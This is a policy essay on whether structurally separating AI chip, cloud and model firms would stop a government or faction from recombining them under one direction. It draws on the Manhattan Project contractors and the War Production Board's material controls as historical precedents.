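# How governments can recombine separately owned AI firms through command, procurement or takeover

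## What separation of the AI industry is, and how a state could undo it

Structural separation is economic regulation that forbids a company from owning businesses in two or more specified lines of work. American lawmakers used it widely until the 1970s, on railroads and banks among others. Since 2023, some legal scholars and policy researchers have argued for applying it to artificial intelligence, so that companies that sell computing power could not also own the companies that build AI models with it. Their main concern is private monopoly, but the question here is whether the same rule would restrain a government, or a faction in control of one, that wanted the whole industry to follow its orders.

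### Three layers and their owners

People in the industry speak of an AI "stack", a set of layers that each depend on the one below. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) lists four: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When the article was written, the application ChatGPT used OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Azure ran on processors that Nvidia designed and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, produced. Applications, the products people use, matter least for state power, since a government that commands the other three layers can build its own. "AI stack" here therefore means chips, cloud and models.

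The chip layer covers several trades. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) places ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, in this layer alongside Nvidia and TSMC. The cloud layer consists of companies that rent out computing from their data centers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold about two-thirds of the market and operate roughly six in ten of the world's AI data centers, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025). The model layer contains frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable models.

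Alphabet, Google's parent, is the clearest case of a company spanning all three layers. It designs its own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), rents out computing through Google Cloud, and develops the Gemini models, which draw on the work of DeepMind, a lab it bought for $650 million. Amazon is nearly as clear a case. It designs AI chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs and runs Amazon Web Services. It also develops its own Nova models (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Microsoft owns the Azure cloud business and has designed chips too, but as of September 2025 its position in models rested largely on its investment of nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, whose models it used to build its Copilot chatbot.

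TSMC works only at the chip layer, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly develop models, and model developers generally rent their computing. But separate ownership is a matter of degree, even among these firms. According to Ramzanali's 2025 figures, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Alphabet held 14% of it. Anthropic has also made Amazon its primary cloud provider and uses Amazon's chips.

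### What the rule would forbid, and whom it binds

The usual precedent for separation is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railroads from carrying goods from companies in which they held a stake, with an exception for one commodity. This kept a railroad that owned a coal mine from favoring its own coal. Narechania and Sitaraman think cloud companies pose the same problem, because they sell computing to labs whose models compete with their own. They also like the rule because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, which is much simpler than auditing how it treats each customer.

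A state that separates the layers has to choose where to cut, and the choice isn't obvious. Narechania and Sitaraman would cut above the cloud, between computing and everything built on it, though they concede in a footnote that regulators might reasonably leave chips and cloud together. Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, has turned the idea into a sample bill that cuts in the same place. Twelve months after enactment, no company that offers basic cloud services could "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that develops or sells AI models. Control starts at 25% of a company's stock, profits or board seats. Beneficial interest is broader and covers anyone with access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions. That would probably include Alphabet, which owns 14% of Anthropic.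 Cloud companies and AI model businesses could not share directors or staff either.

Under this bill, Alphabet would have to give up either Google Cloud or Gemini, but could keep designing chips for any cloud business it retained. Meta would not have to give up anything, because the bill exempts companies that use their own data centers for their own purposes. Ramzanali concedes that this leaves some vertical integration in place. A government could therefore still find a single company with both large data centers and the people to train models in them, even in a "separated" industry.

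The newest proposal comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress from Seattle. Her office's October 1 announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson 2026), lists structural separation among the terms of a federal charter that every AI company would need. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and the framework would prohibit interlocking boards and cross-holdings of shares. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made much of the modern case for separations in her academic work. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that she praised the framework, but the remarks it quotes are about charters in general. Researchers at the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute have called for or discussed a separation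 at the cloud layer as well.

None of this is law in the United States. Jayapal's earlier Ending Platform Monopolies Act would likely have covered the three big cloud providers. The House Judiciary Committee approved it in 2021, but Congress never passed it. In late November 2026 her charter plan was still a framework, with no bill and no definition of "AI company". Democrats won both chambers that month, which improves the plan's chances of a hearing, but President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. The position abroad is less clear. Ramzanali cites studies of the cloud market by competition authorities in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Japan, but these studies do not require any company to separate, and the separation statutes he lists are American. His survey gives no example of a country that has divided its AI stack by law, though it does not rule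 one out.

All of these proposals bind companies. Ramzanali's prohibition applies to the cloud provider, and his definition of a "person", taken from American antitrust law, mentions corporations and associations but not the government. A closing section adds that nothing in the act shall "limit the application of any law". This is a standard provision, as he notes, but it means that the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones, would apply to the separated companies just as it applies to Alphabet today.

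*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024), published by the same center at Vanderbilt, explains how a president could use that statute to buy AI chips ahead of other customers and build a government cloud with them. Ramzanali says the proposal is worth considering, and Narechania and Sitaraman also favor a public cloud. These advocates want to break up private power and give the state more computing of its own, so the rules they propose are unlikely to restrain the state as well.

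### Ownership, control and direction

Take a chipmaker, a cloud company and a frontier lab with different shareholders and no director in common. The government wants a model for some military purpose. It orders processors from the chipmaker for delivery to the cloud company, reserves the cloud company's data centers for the lab, and orders the lab to train the model. Each company fills the government's order before any other. (For chips the legal basis already exists, on Dodge's reading, in what officials call a rated order, one that a supplier must accept and fill first, subject to stated exceptions. Whether that power extends to training a model is less settled.)

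For as long as the order lasts, the government has direction, the power to decide what a given piece of capacity does next, in all three layers. Ownership has not changed, so the same shareholders collect the profits and can sell their shares at any time. Control, the power to choose directors and settle a company's strategy, has not changed either. The three boards still set prices, hire executives and decide what to do with any capacity the government leaves free.

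This is re-aggregation, which means bringing separately owned layers under one direction. A separation statute of the kind proposed would not cover it. A regulator checking the share registers would find three independent companies. Ramzanali's broad test of beneficial interest would not help much, because the bill restricts the cloud company, and the government's order gives that company no interest in the lab.

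Direction is also weaker than ownership. The government in the example cannot dismiss the lab's chief executive or sell its data centers, and it relies on engineers who work for someone else and can resign. Once the companies have filled the order, the government loses its control unless it places another. A government can also direct a company by forbidding things. The Trump administration did this with export controls on two Anthropic models, which it had lifted by early July 2026, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a ban limits where a lab's product can go but does not join the lab to a cloud provider or a chipmaker, so it is not re-aggregation on its own.

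### Six routes

Governments have several ways to get from three independent companies to one direction, and they often combine them.

- A compulsory order obliges a company to supply the government, usually at a price and ahead of its other customers.
- A secret directive obliges a company to hand over data or open its systems, and forbids it to tell anyone.
- Purchasing requires no compulsion, since a government that is a large enough customer in every layer can write the same demands into each contract.
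- Pressure on boards works on the people who run the company: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 and had his job back 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the directors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount.
- Seizure puts the government in possession of a business, which it then runs, usually for a limited time and without taking title.
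- Nationalization makes the government the owner.

Only nationalization permanently changes who owns the company, so it is the only route that a rule about ownership might apply to in principle. The other five leave legal title in private hands. Some writers call a steady growth in state control without ownership "soft nationalization".

### Mobilization and entrenchment

The order for a military model could come from two very different governments, and the chipmaker's shipping department would receive the same paperwork in either case. In the first case, the country is at war, the legislature has approved the money, its committees know what the model is for, and voters can remove the people who asked for it. In the second, a faction inside the executive wants the model to watch its opponents before an election and has told nobody outside its circle. If some company leaders are in on the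 plan, the faction and the companies together form a state-linked coalition.

So the legal form of an order does not settle which situation one is looking at. Better evidence is whether anyone outside the executive can see the order, stop it, and remove the people who gave it. Written safeguards help less, because many of them depend on the judgment of the official they are supposed to check. Dodge gives an example from the purchasing side of the Defense Production Act. Transactions above $50 million require congressional approval, but the president can waive that requirement in a national emergency, or by finding that a shortage would severely impair national defense, and presidents frequently waive the act's restrictions.

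The powers in Jayapal's framework could also be used well or abused. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, renewed every ten years, and federal inspectors could directly order an emergency shutdown, Broadband Breakfast reports. An accountable government could use those powers to stop a dangerous system, but a faction could use the same law that separated the companies to discipline a lab that refused to cooperate.

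Separation is meant to delay a faction that is trying to make itself permanent, but it also delays a legitimate government that needs the industry's help in a war, and supporters of the rule have to answer for that harm. From a democracy that organized its factories quickly, with owners and workers who mostly wanted to help, we can learn how fast separate companies can work as one, but much less about what they would do for a government they feared or thought illegitimate. Some cases shift from legitimate use to entrenchment midway, when a power that a legislature granted for an emergency outlives the emergency.

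### Four questions for every case

The cases run from the Second World War to the AI contracts of 2026 and appear to have little in common. We can compare them by asking what legal power the government used, whether the firms could refuse, how long integration took, and what ended it.

The legal power a government uses determines which remedies are available. A legislature can amend a statute or let it expire, and a court can strike down an order, but neither can do much about a phone call to a director. If the government only bought things, there may be no coercive power to repeal.

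A company's legal right to refuse a government often differs from its practical ability to do so. It may be free to turn down a contract but unable to survive the loss of business that follows. Here, a holdout is a company that refuses to cooperate and can sustain the refusal. It is disputed whether a divided industry produces more holdouts than one with a few large, integrated companies. The answer depends largely on whether the government can find another supplier in the same layer.

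Separation might delay a government's efforts to combine AI firms even where it cannot prevent them. Judges, legislators and employees need time to notice what is happening and respond, so a rule that made integration take a year instead of two weeks would be worth having. But there is reason to expect a shorter delay in AI, because separate companies in the stack have to trade with each other to function. Anthropic's models, for example, already run on Amazon's chips in Amazon's data centers. A government that wanted those layers to work together could take over the existing commercial relationship and change whose computing jobs get priority.

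An arrangement of this kind can end when a war ends, a statute expires, a court intervenes, or the government itself falls. It can also continue. AI differs from most of the historical cases in what a government can keep afterward. A government that returns a steel mill to its owners no longer has the mill, but a trained model is a file, so a government that has obtained a copy can give the lab back its independence and keep the model. It would still need chips and data centers to run it.

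## The Manhattan Project: one weapon built by many private contractors

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, put many separately owned companies and universities to work on a single product. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge in June 1942, and General Leslie Groves ran the project from that September. The contractors kept their own shareholders, trustees and boards throughout, so a rule against common ownership would not have affected the project.

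### From ore to bomb

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and has to be separated from the rest, a process called enrichment. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, where ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. Nobody knew in 1942 which route would succeed, so the Army paid for both.

Most of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo, with smaller amounts from Canada and the American West. Several chemical companies, including DuPont, refined it for the Army. DuPont ran one of three parallel lines that turned ore into metal, according to the Department of Energy's official history page *DuPont Company*.

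Enrichment took place at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in two main plants. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Kodak, operated Y-12, which used magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium. Union Carbide ran K-25, which pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up a subsidiary, Kellex, to design K-25. In 1945 Union Carbide's partly enriched uranium went to Tennessee Eastman at Y-12 for final enrichment.

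DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, using physics from the University of Chicago. Weapon design was the last step. Scientists gathered at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to do this work in early 1943, according to *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones, 1985). The University of California held the contract there and handled payroll and purchasing, while the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, answered to Groves.

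The Army linked these steps by acting as the intermediary between contractors. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago drew up that September, shows how this worked for plutonium. The government supplied the uranium, and DuPont's job ended when it handed over plutonium at the plant. DuPont dealt with the Army for both the supply and the handover, so it did not need agreements with a mining company or with Los Alamos.

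The Army originally chose one firm, Stone and Webster, as overall engineer and builder, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account that the government released in August 1945. By October 1942 the work had proved too scattered and complicated for a single company, and Groves gave the plutonium plants to DuPont. The Army itself therefore divided the work among more firms, partly for speed. This is some evidence that a divided industry need not slow a government down, at least where the government can coordinate the firms.

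### The instruments

The usual contract for the big plants was cost-plus-fixed-fee, under which the government reimbursed the contractor's costs and paid a fee agreed in advance. The contractor carried little financial risk and could not increase its fee by spending more. A fixed price would have been guesswork. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and DuPont was building a plant to make roughly a pound a day.

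Contractors could start work under a short letter contract before the full contract was ready. DuPont signed a letter contract in December 1942 and worked under it for about nine months before the parties were ready to sign the full one. Harshaw, a chemical company in Cleveland, also had a letter contract with the War Department in January 1944 and a formal one in May.

The government owned the plants and the companies ran them, an arrangement officials call government-owned, contractor-operated. Such a company supplies managers and engineers but has no factory to withhold. The Army also had first call on scarce materials through the top rating in the wartime priority system. The Manhattan District's own history describes a policy of controlling inventions through patents. DuPont's contract gave every patent right to the government, which would have made it easier to bring in another operator.

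Secrecy also helped to hold the project together. The Army gave each group only the information it needed for its own part of the work, a practice called compartmentalization. Few people at Hanford knew the whole plan. According to the memorandum, engineers and supervisors learned what they had to do "but not why", and draftsmen and construction workers knew nothing about the purpose. The parties admitted that this harmed speed and quality. But it helped the government both to keep secrets from Germany and to avoid objections from workers, who could not object to a weapon they did not know they were building.

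Few of the members of Congress who voted for the project's funding knew what it would buy, and the administration did not brief even the House leaders until 1944. The project counts as mobilization rather than entrenchment because an elected government ran it while fighting a declared war. But it does badly on the test of whether anyone outside the executive could see the order and stop it.

### How DuPont came to sign

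DuPont joined the project in stages. In August and September 1942 it lent chemical engineers to Chicago for work that the Corps of Engineers described only as having great military importance. On October 3 it agreed to help design a plant for separating plutonium, still without knowing where the plutonium would come from or what it was for. Groves then tried to persuade the company to join the whole plutonium effort, including the reactors, and met its officials on October 31.

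The company was reluctant because its expertise was in chemistry rather than nuclear physics and other war work had already left it short of technical staff. Its engineers went to Chicago and reported grave difficulties, though none was clearly fatal. DuPont then suggested that the government compare plutonium with the rival processes before deciding, and three of its employees joined the five-man committee that made the comparison. The official history *The Manhattan Project* instead treats those committee seats as one of Groves's ways of drawing the company in, and both versions may be true. After the committee reported, the government asked again, DuPont repeated its reluctance, and the government insisted. DuPont signed on December 21, about seven weeks after the October meeting.

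Accounts differ on whether DuPont ever refused. *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008), a Ninth Circuit ruling on radiation injuries near the plant, says DuPont first refused and then gave way. The Department of Energy's account describes the company as only hesitant and says Groves was encouraged that it had not withdrawn. The 1943 memorandum refers to "extreme reluctance", but it also assigns responsibility for a disaster at the plant, so DuPont had good reason to put its doubts in writing.

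Neither the memorandum nor the Department of Energy's history mentions any threat to compel the company. Groves relied on persuasion, telling DuPont that the president considered the work vital, that no other company could do it, and that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president at the time, recalled in *Walter S. Carpenter's Interview*, a 1965 recording from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, "We had really no alternative". He was talking about duty, as it seemed unthinkable to him that an American company with DuPont's history would turn the job down.

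In 1942, officials argued that the project was urgent partly because Germany was probably working on the same weapon. DuPont had no independent way to check this. The Army's own intelligence mission found in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, but Hanford was already running by then. The officials seem to have believed their argument, but a company would have had no way to check it even if they hadn't.

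Groves also had very few people to convince. Carpenter recalled that about nine members of the executive committee knew the details and made the decision. The full board of around 30 ratified it without further discussion, and he remarked that approval by a board that size "is apt to be rather perfunctory" when it trusts its officers. A state-linked coalition that wanted a company's cooperation would only have to win over a similarly small group.

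### What DuPont asked for

DuPont's fee was one dollar, and according to Groves's memoir, excerpted in the blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, even that was included only for legal reasons. The company would also return any unspent part of its overhead allowance. DuPont had been accused of profiteering after the First World War, when critics called arms suppliers "merchants of death", and Carpenter admitted that refusing a profit this time was "not entirely unselfish".

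In exchange, DuPont wanted protection. Carpenter thought an accident at Hanford could have wiped out the company, and the government agreed to bear the losses and liabilities. At DuPont's request, the scientific administrator Vannevar Bush put this in a letter to President Roosevelt, who initialed his approval. The precaution was reasonable. Decades later, more than 2,000 people living near Hanford sued DuPont and its successors over radioactive iodine from the plant, and the Ninth Circuit held that the companies could not escape liability merely because they had been working for the government.

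DuPont insisted on full control of the engineering too. It dropped the Chicago scientists' plan to cool the reactors with helium and chose water, though the university reviewed its major technical decisions. The government decided how much to build, and cut the number of reactors from four to three. The Army decided what the capacity was for and DuPont decided how to run it, which is close to the distinction drawn earlier between direction and control.

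None of these terms gave DuPont a say over the bomb. The memorandum records that DuPont had no opinion on whether plutonium would work as a weapon, and that the government took full responsibility for the material on delivery. If Groves was right that nobody else could do the job, DuPont was in a strong bargaining position. It used that position to limit its risk, and the government gave up very little that it cared about.

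In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement and promised to stay only until the end of October 1946. Groves called this "most unfortunate", and the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, pleaded with Carpenter, who politely declined. General Electric took over on September 1, 1946, also without profit. DuPont was free to refuse in peacetime, but the government lost only a manager, because the reactors stayed in place and another company was eager to run them.

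### Scale and speed

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took employment figures from the project's records. The contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak, in June 1944, and hired about 610,000 in all by the end of 1946, although some people may have been counted twice. Turnover was very high. Construction at Hanford lost an average of 20% of its workers a month, with three resignations for every dismissal. The turnover did not stop the project, because most of those workers were replaceable.

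Most of the money went into plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at $1.89 billion, using figures from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history. Oak Ridge cost nearly $1.2 billion and Hanford $390 million. Los Alamos, the best-known site, cost $74 million, or about 4% of the total. Monthly figures from the same history, which a reader copied below Wellerstein's article, continue to December 1946 and total $2.19 billion.

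Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944, 21 months after DuPont signed, and the first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945. Nearly all of those two years went on building new kinds of plants for a process that scientists had only just demonstrated, so that period is a poor measure of how long it takes to combine separate companies. Persuading DuPont took seven weeks, and the company was already doing related work for the Army during that time.

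### The monopoly after the war

Government ownership continued after the war ended in August 1945. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in place of the Army and called for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". The government had to own production plants and reactors, and the Commission controlled technical information, outside the normal patent system. Congress had used open legislation to turn an emergency arrangement for building one weapon into the ordinary law of an industry, with no end date.

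Contractors went on running the plants. The title page of *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) still lists the University of California as the operator of Los Alamos under contract to the Commission. DuPont returned in 1950 to build new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, after asking for full responsibility and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it. It again charged a dollar, and Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the government had only just paid the dollar it owed from the first contract. DuPont ran the site until 1989.

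These companies could make suggestions, but the Commission made the final decisions. General Electric asked to let Hanford's uranium cool longer before processing, which would have released less radioactive iodine. The Commission refused, and the company continued as before.

The government owned all nuclear material for 18 years. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) announced the end of mandatory government ownership of the fuel. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) kept federal regulation in place. A statute could therefore undo the monopoly, but this took a Congress that wanted a commercial nuclear industry, and it happened long after the emergency had passed.

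### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Army was the only customer for plutonium. Chipmakers, cloud companies and frontier labs have thousands of customers, so a government that wants their capacity has to take it from other customers, who will probably complain. Commercial income can also support a company that turns the government down. In this respect the AI industry looks harder to direct than the bomb contractors were, although a company with more business also has more that a government can threaten.

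Who owns the facilities probably matters more than how many companies are involved. When DuPont left Hanford, the Army kept the reactors. If Amazon stopped working with the government today, Amazon would keep its data centers, and the government would have to seize them or rent elsewhere. A public cloud of the kind Dodge proposes, like most versions of an "AI Manhattan Project", would give the state its own machines, which any competent contractor could run. But private data centers already exist, and a government that got hold of them would not have to spend two years building. The seven weeks it took to sign up DuPont may therefore be a better guide to the delay than the 26 months before plutonium reached Los Alamos.

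Knowledge is the hardest of the three to compare. The Army could keep plutonium chemistry secret because hardly anyone outside the project knew any. AI researchers publish, change employers and know roughly what their rivals are doing, so a government could not easily compartmentalize the whole field. It could much more easily hide the purpose of a particular job. A chipmaker does not normally know what its processors will compute, and a cloud company may know little about what its customers run, so both are already in roughly the position of Hanford's draftsmen. But if the government wants a lab to train a model for a special task, the lab's engineers have to see the training data and the tests, which would be hard to disguise for a system meant to watch political opponents. If the government only wants to use a general model that the lab has already built, the engineers may never learn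 what it is used for.

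## The War Production Board: directing an economy without owning it

From January 1942 until late 1945, the War Production Board decided which American factories could have scarce materials and which civilian goods they had to stop making. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had one product and one customer, the Board dealt with tens of thousands of firms that competed for the same steel. It did not own these firms and, for the most part, did not buy what they made. It is therefore the closer precedent for a government trying to direct a whole industry whose firms have different owners.

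### The legal powers

From 1940 the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones. After Pearl Harbor, Congress passed two War Powers Acts. The first, in December 1941, let the president move functions between agencies, even when a statute had assigned them to a particular agency. The second, in March 1942, confirmed his power to allocate scarce materials and facilities and made it a crime to break the allocation rules.

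President Roosevelt gave most of his power over industry to Donald Nelson, a former Sears purchasing executive who chaired the War Production Board. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war administration, says the Board only advised Nelson. He could have taken over military buying, but he left it with the Army, the Navy and the other purchasing agencies because he thought a change would slow production. As a result, some officials ordered the tanks while others divided up the steel, and this split caused much of the Board's early trouble.

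### Why priority ratings failed

War contracts carried ratings, and a supplier had to fill the orders with the highest rating first. The first rating scale had three letters, each with ten grades. A contractor could pass its rating on to its own suppliers for any material it thought it needed.

Nobody had a reason to assign a low priority rating. As Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) point out in *The Paradox of Planning*, an official who gave every contract an A-1 could not be blamed for a late delivery. Contractors rated their subcontracts the same way. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later added AA and AAA above it.

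Congress then appropriated almost $100 billion within six months, and in the first half of 1942 the purchasing agencies signed contracts worth more than the economy had ever produced in a year. Officials called a high priority rating a "hunting license" because it let the holder look for materials but no longer guaranteed them. Merchant shipbuilders took steel that the Navy needed, and the Navy took aluminum needed for aircraft. Locomotive factories switched to making tanks even though the country needed locomotives more.

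A priority rating determines which of two orders is filled first, but it doesn't add capacity, and it is no help once most orders have the same rating. A government that let each of its agencies rate orders for AI chips would have the same problem.

### Closing the civilian market

The Board did better by telling firms what they could not make. It issued about 350 limitation orders, which cut or banned production of particular goods except on military contracts, and about 400 orders against using scarce materials in products such as car trim and baby carriages. The best known ban stopped civilian car production in early 1942.

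Conversion was slow at first. In March Guthrie, a businessman on the Board's staff, resigned over delays in converting the refrigerator, radio and carpet industries, among others. The publicity embarrassed Nelson, and the Board began issuing limitation orders in large numbers. By April 21 he could say that conversion would be complete by the end of May, less than five months after the Board began work.

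These orders also made it harder for a company to refuse war work. A carmaker could not go back to selling cars, and *Defensive War* gives the limits on civilian production as one reason industry became eager for military contracts. Generous prices were another. A government with powers as broad as those of 1942 could put the same pressure on a cloud company or a frontier lab by restricting what data centers may do for ordinary customers. It would also need a public willing to go without, as Americans were then.

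### How three metals steered the rest

The Board first tried to replace the ratings by rationing materials plant by plant from Washington, using forms on which each manufacturer listed its orders and stocks. The Army and some large industrialists thought this unworkable. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from a military procurement agency, replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan. He announced the plan in November 1942, and it became compulsory the following July.

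The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Almost nothing a military service wanted could be built without at least one of these metals, so *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same Bureau of the Budget history, compares them to a "rudder". Suppose the Navy wanted destroyers in the last quarter of 1943.

1. The Navy's shipbuilders drew up bills of materials, which listed the metal that each ship needed, including scrap. The Navy added up the totals and sent them to the Board. It did this as a "claimant agency", one of the government bodies that applied for metal on behalf of their programs. There were seven at first, and 14 by August 1943 in the list given by U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).
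2. The Board compared all the requests with the expected supply and gave each claimant an allotment. If the Navy got less than it had asked for, it had to cut or delay something.
3. The Navy divided its allotment among its prime contractors, the firms that dealt with it directly. Each share came with a number that worked as a ration ticket.
4. A shipyard kept the metal it needed for its own work and passed the rest of its allotment to its subcontractors, who passed portions to their own suppliers.
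5. The last firm in the chain put the number on its order to a steel mill. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the Board.

Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Manufacturers that sold standard products to many customers got their metal directly from the Board because no single claimant could represent them.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the Board's figures for that quarter:

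| Metal | Claimants asked for | Expected supply | Board allotted | Claimants passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminum (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The claimants asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills were likely to make. The Board allotted them about 85% of that request, still more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. The claimants then passed on less than they had been allotted, partly because they had overstated their needs.

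The War Production Board's official instructions, *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), describe a system in which the Board centrally controlled how materials were divided among agencies and left the detailed distribution to the agencies and their contractors. Nobody at the Board had to know who supplied a shipyard with pumps, because the ration tickets followed contracts that the firms had already made with each other.

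AI processors are the obvious modern equivalent, because every cloud company and frontier lab needs them and very few companies can make them. A government could allot processors, or hours of data-center time, to its agencies, which would pass them to labs along with the work. It would not have to understand how a lab trains a model. However, control over new chips alone would take effect slowly, because a cloud company keeps the processors it already has, whereas a shipyard needed new steel for every ship.

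Even in 1943, allocating the three metals was not quite enough, because shipyards could have plenty of steel and still lack valves or motors. From that February, buyers needed the Board's approval to order the scarcest components. The Board could choose the factory, and the manufacturer had to accept the order if the customer met its regular price and terms. The Board could also move orders from an overloaded plant to one with spare capacity, even one owned by a competitor. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the Manhattan Project's own history, records that the project also used these controls, including metal allotments and directives that overrode other production.

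Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to deserve the credit many historians have given it for winning the war of production. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Using statistical tests, they find that growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no acceleration in between. They also see the plan as a retreat from central planning, because it covered fewer materials than its predecessor and left more decisions to contractors. They instead compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which the government offered attractive prices and firms hurried to profit from them. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942.

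The timing evidence is good on how much American industry made but weaker on whether the Board could decide what industry made, since a plan might move steel from one kind of ship to another without raising the total. Still, if money was the main cause of the increase in output, as the timing suggests, a government with a large enough budget could direct separate companies with fairly little compulsion.

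### Getting rivals to work together

Competing companies had to pool information about capacity and materials, which could have brought antitrust charges in peacetime. The Board set up more than 750 industry advisory committees and tried to keep them within the law by limiting them to advice, giving them no confidential information, and requiring their members to represent small firms as well as large ones.

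The oil industry had more freedom. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, who coordinated petroleum policy, recruited his deputy and other officers from the industry. Under an agreement with the Justice Department, he had committees of oil executives carry out programs as well as plan them.

Under the Small Business Mobilization Act of June 1942, Nelson could certify, after consulting the attorney general, that a particular arrangement between companies would help the war effort. Companies that then followed his written requests were safe from antitrust suits. *World War II and the “Crisis” of Small Business*, a history of the federal agency for small manufacturers, describes the antitrust laws as suspended during the war, but the formal exemption was narrower. A similar clause in another law could greatly weaken a separation statute that has no emergency exemption of its own, if the clause is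 broad enough to cover that statute.

Companies also shared techniques. In December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest rubber companies signed an agreement, sponsored by a government corporation, to share patents and technical information on synthetic rubber. Ford built Consolidated Aircraft's B-24 bomber, and two of Boeing's competitors built Boeing's B-17. This kind of combination is harder to reverse than an allotment of steel, which the Board could cancel at the end of a quarter, because companies keep what they have learned from their rivals.

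Many of the people running the system came from the companies it regulated. Executives known as dollar-a-year men took a nominal government salary while their companies kept paying them. Nelson told a Senate committee that he could not organize war production without them. He barred them from making decisions about their own companies and from running the divisions that supervised their own industries. As a result, some division chiefs knew little about the industries they supervised.

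### Public factories and large contractors

The government owned many of the factories, though not the companies that ran them. *Postlude to War*, from the same official history, puts the new facilities that the government built at $16 billion. Much of this went through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the federal government's main lending agency. It paid for plants, kept the title and leased them to private companies to run. Estimates of the corporation's own investment usually range from $7 billion to a little over $9 billion, depending on what is counted.

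Such a lease removed most of the company's risk. Critics had accused Alcoa, the aluminum producer, of expanding too slowly before the war. Once Defense Plant Corporation contracts offered it substantial profits at little risk, it started building, and its production tripled between 1941 and 1943.

Large firms received most of the contracts. Between June and December 1940, 20 companies won 60% of the value of Army and Navy prime contracts, and 100 companies won 86%, according to an official history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020). The Smaller War Plants Corporation, the agency for small manufacturers, found in *Economic Concentration and World War II* (1946) that 100 corporations had received about two-thirds of the $175 billion in prime contracts awarded between June 1940 and September 1944. The leading hundred therefore took a smaller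 share as the program grew.

These figures overstate how concentrated the work was, because large contractors passed some of it on to smaller firms. They better reflect which firms the government wanted to deal with. Procurement officers were personally responsible for ensuring that companies fulfilled their contracts, and they thought delivery was less certain if they spread the work over many small firms. A large contractor also did some of the government's coordinating, since it found the subcontractors and, under the Controlled Materials Plan, allotted them their metal.

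In a separated AI industry, procurement officers would probably do the same. They might pick one large cloud company as prime contractor and let it hire the lab and order the chips, which would join all three layers under one contract.

### Who was directing whom

The historian Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), stresses how much of the mobilization was public, from government-owned plants to close regulation of private ones. His university, UNC Charlotte, reports in *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017) that business records show antagonism toward this regulation as well as cooperation. On this reading, the state was in charge, but companies responded with a publicity campaign that praised their own part and played down the government's, and they later persuaded people otherwise.

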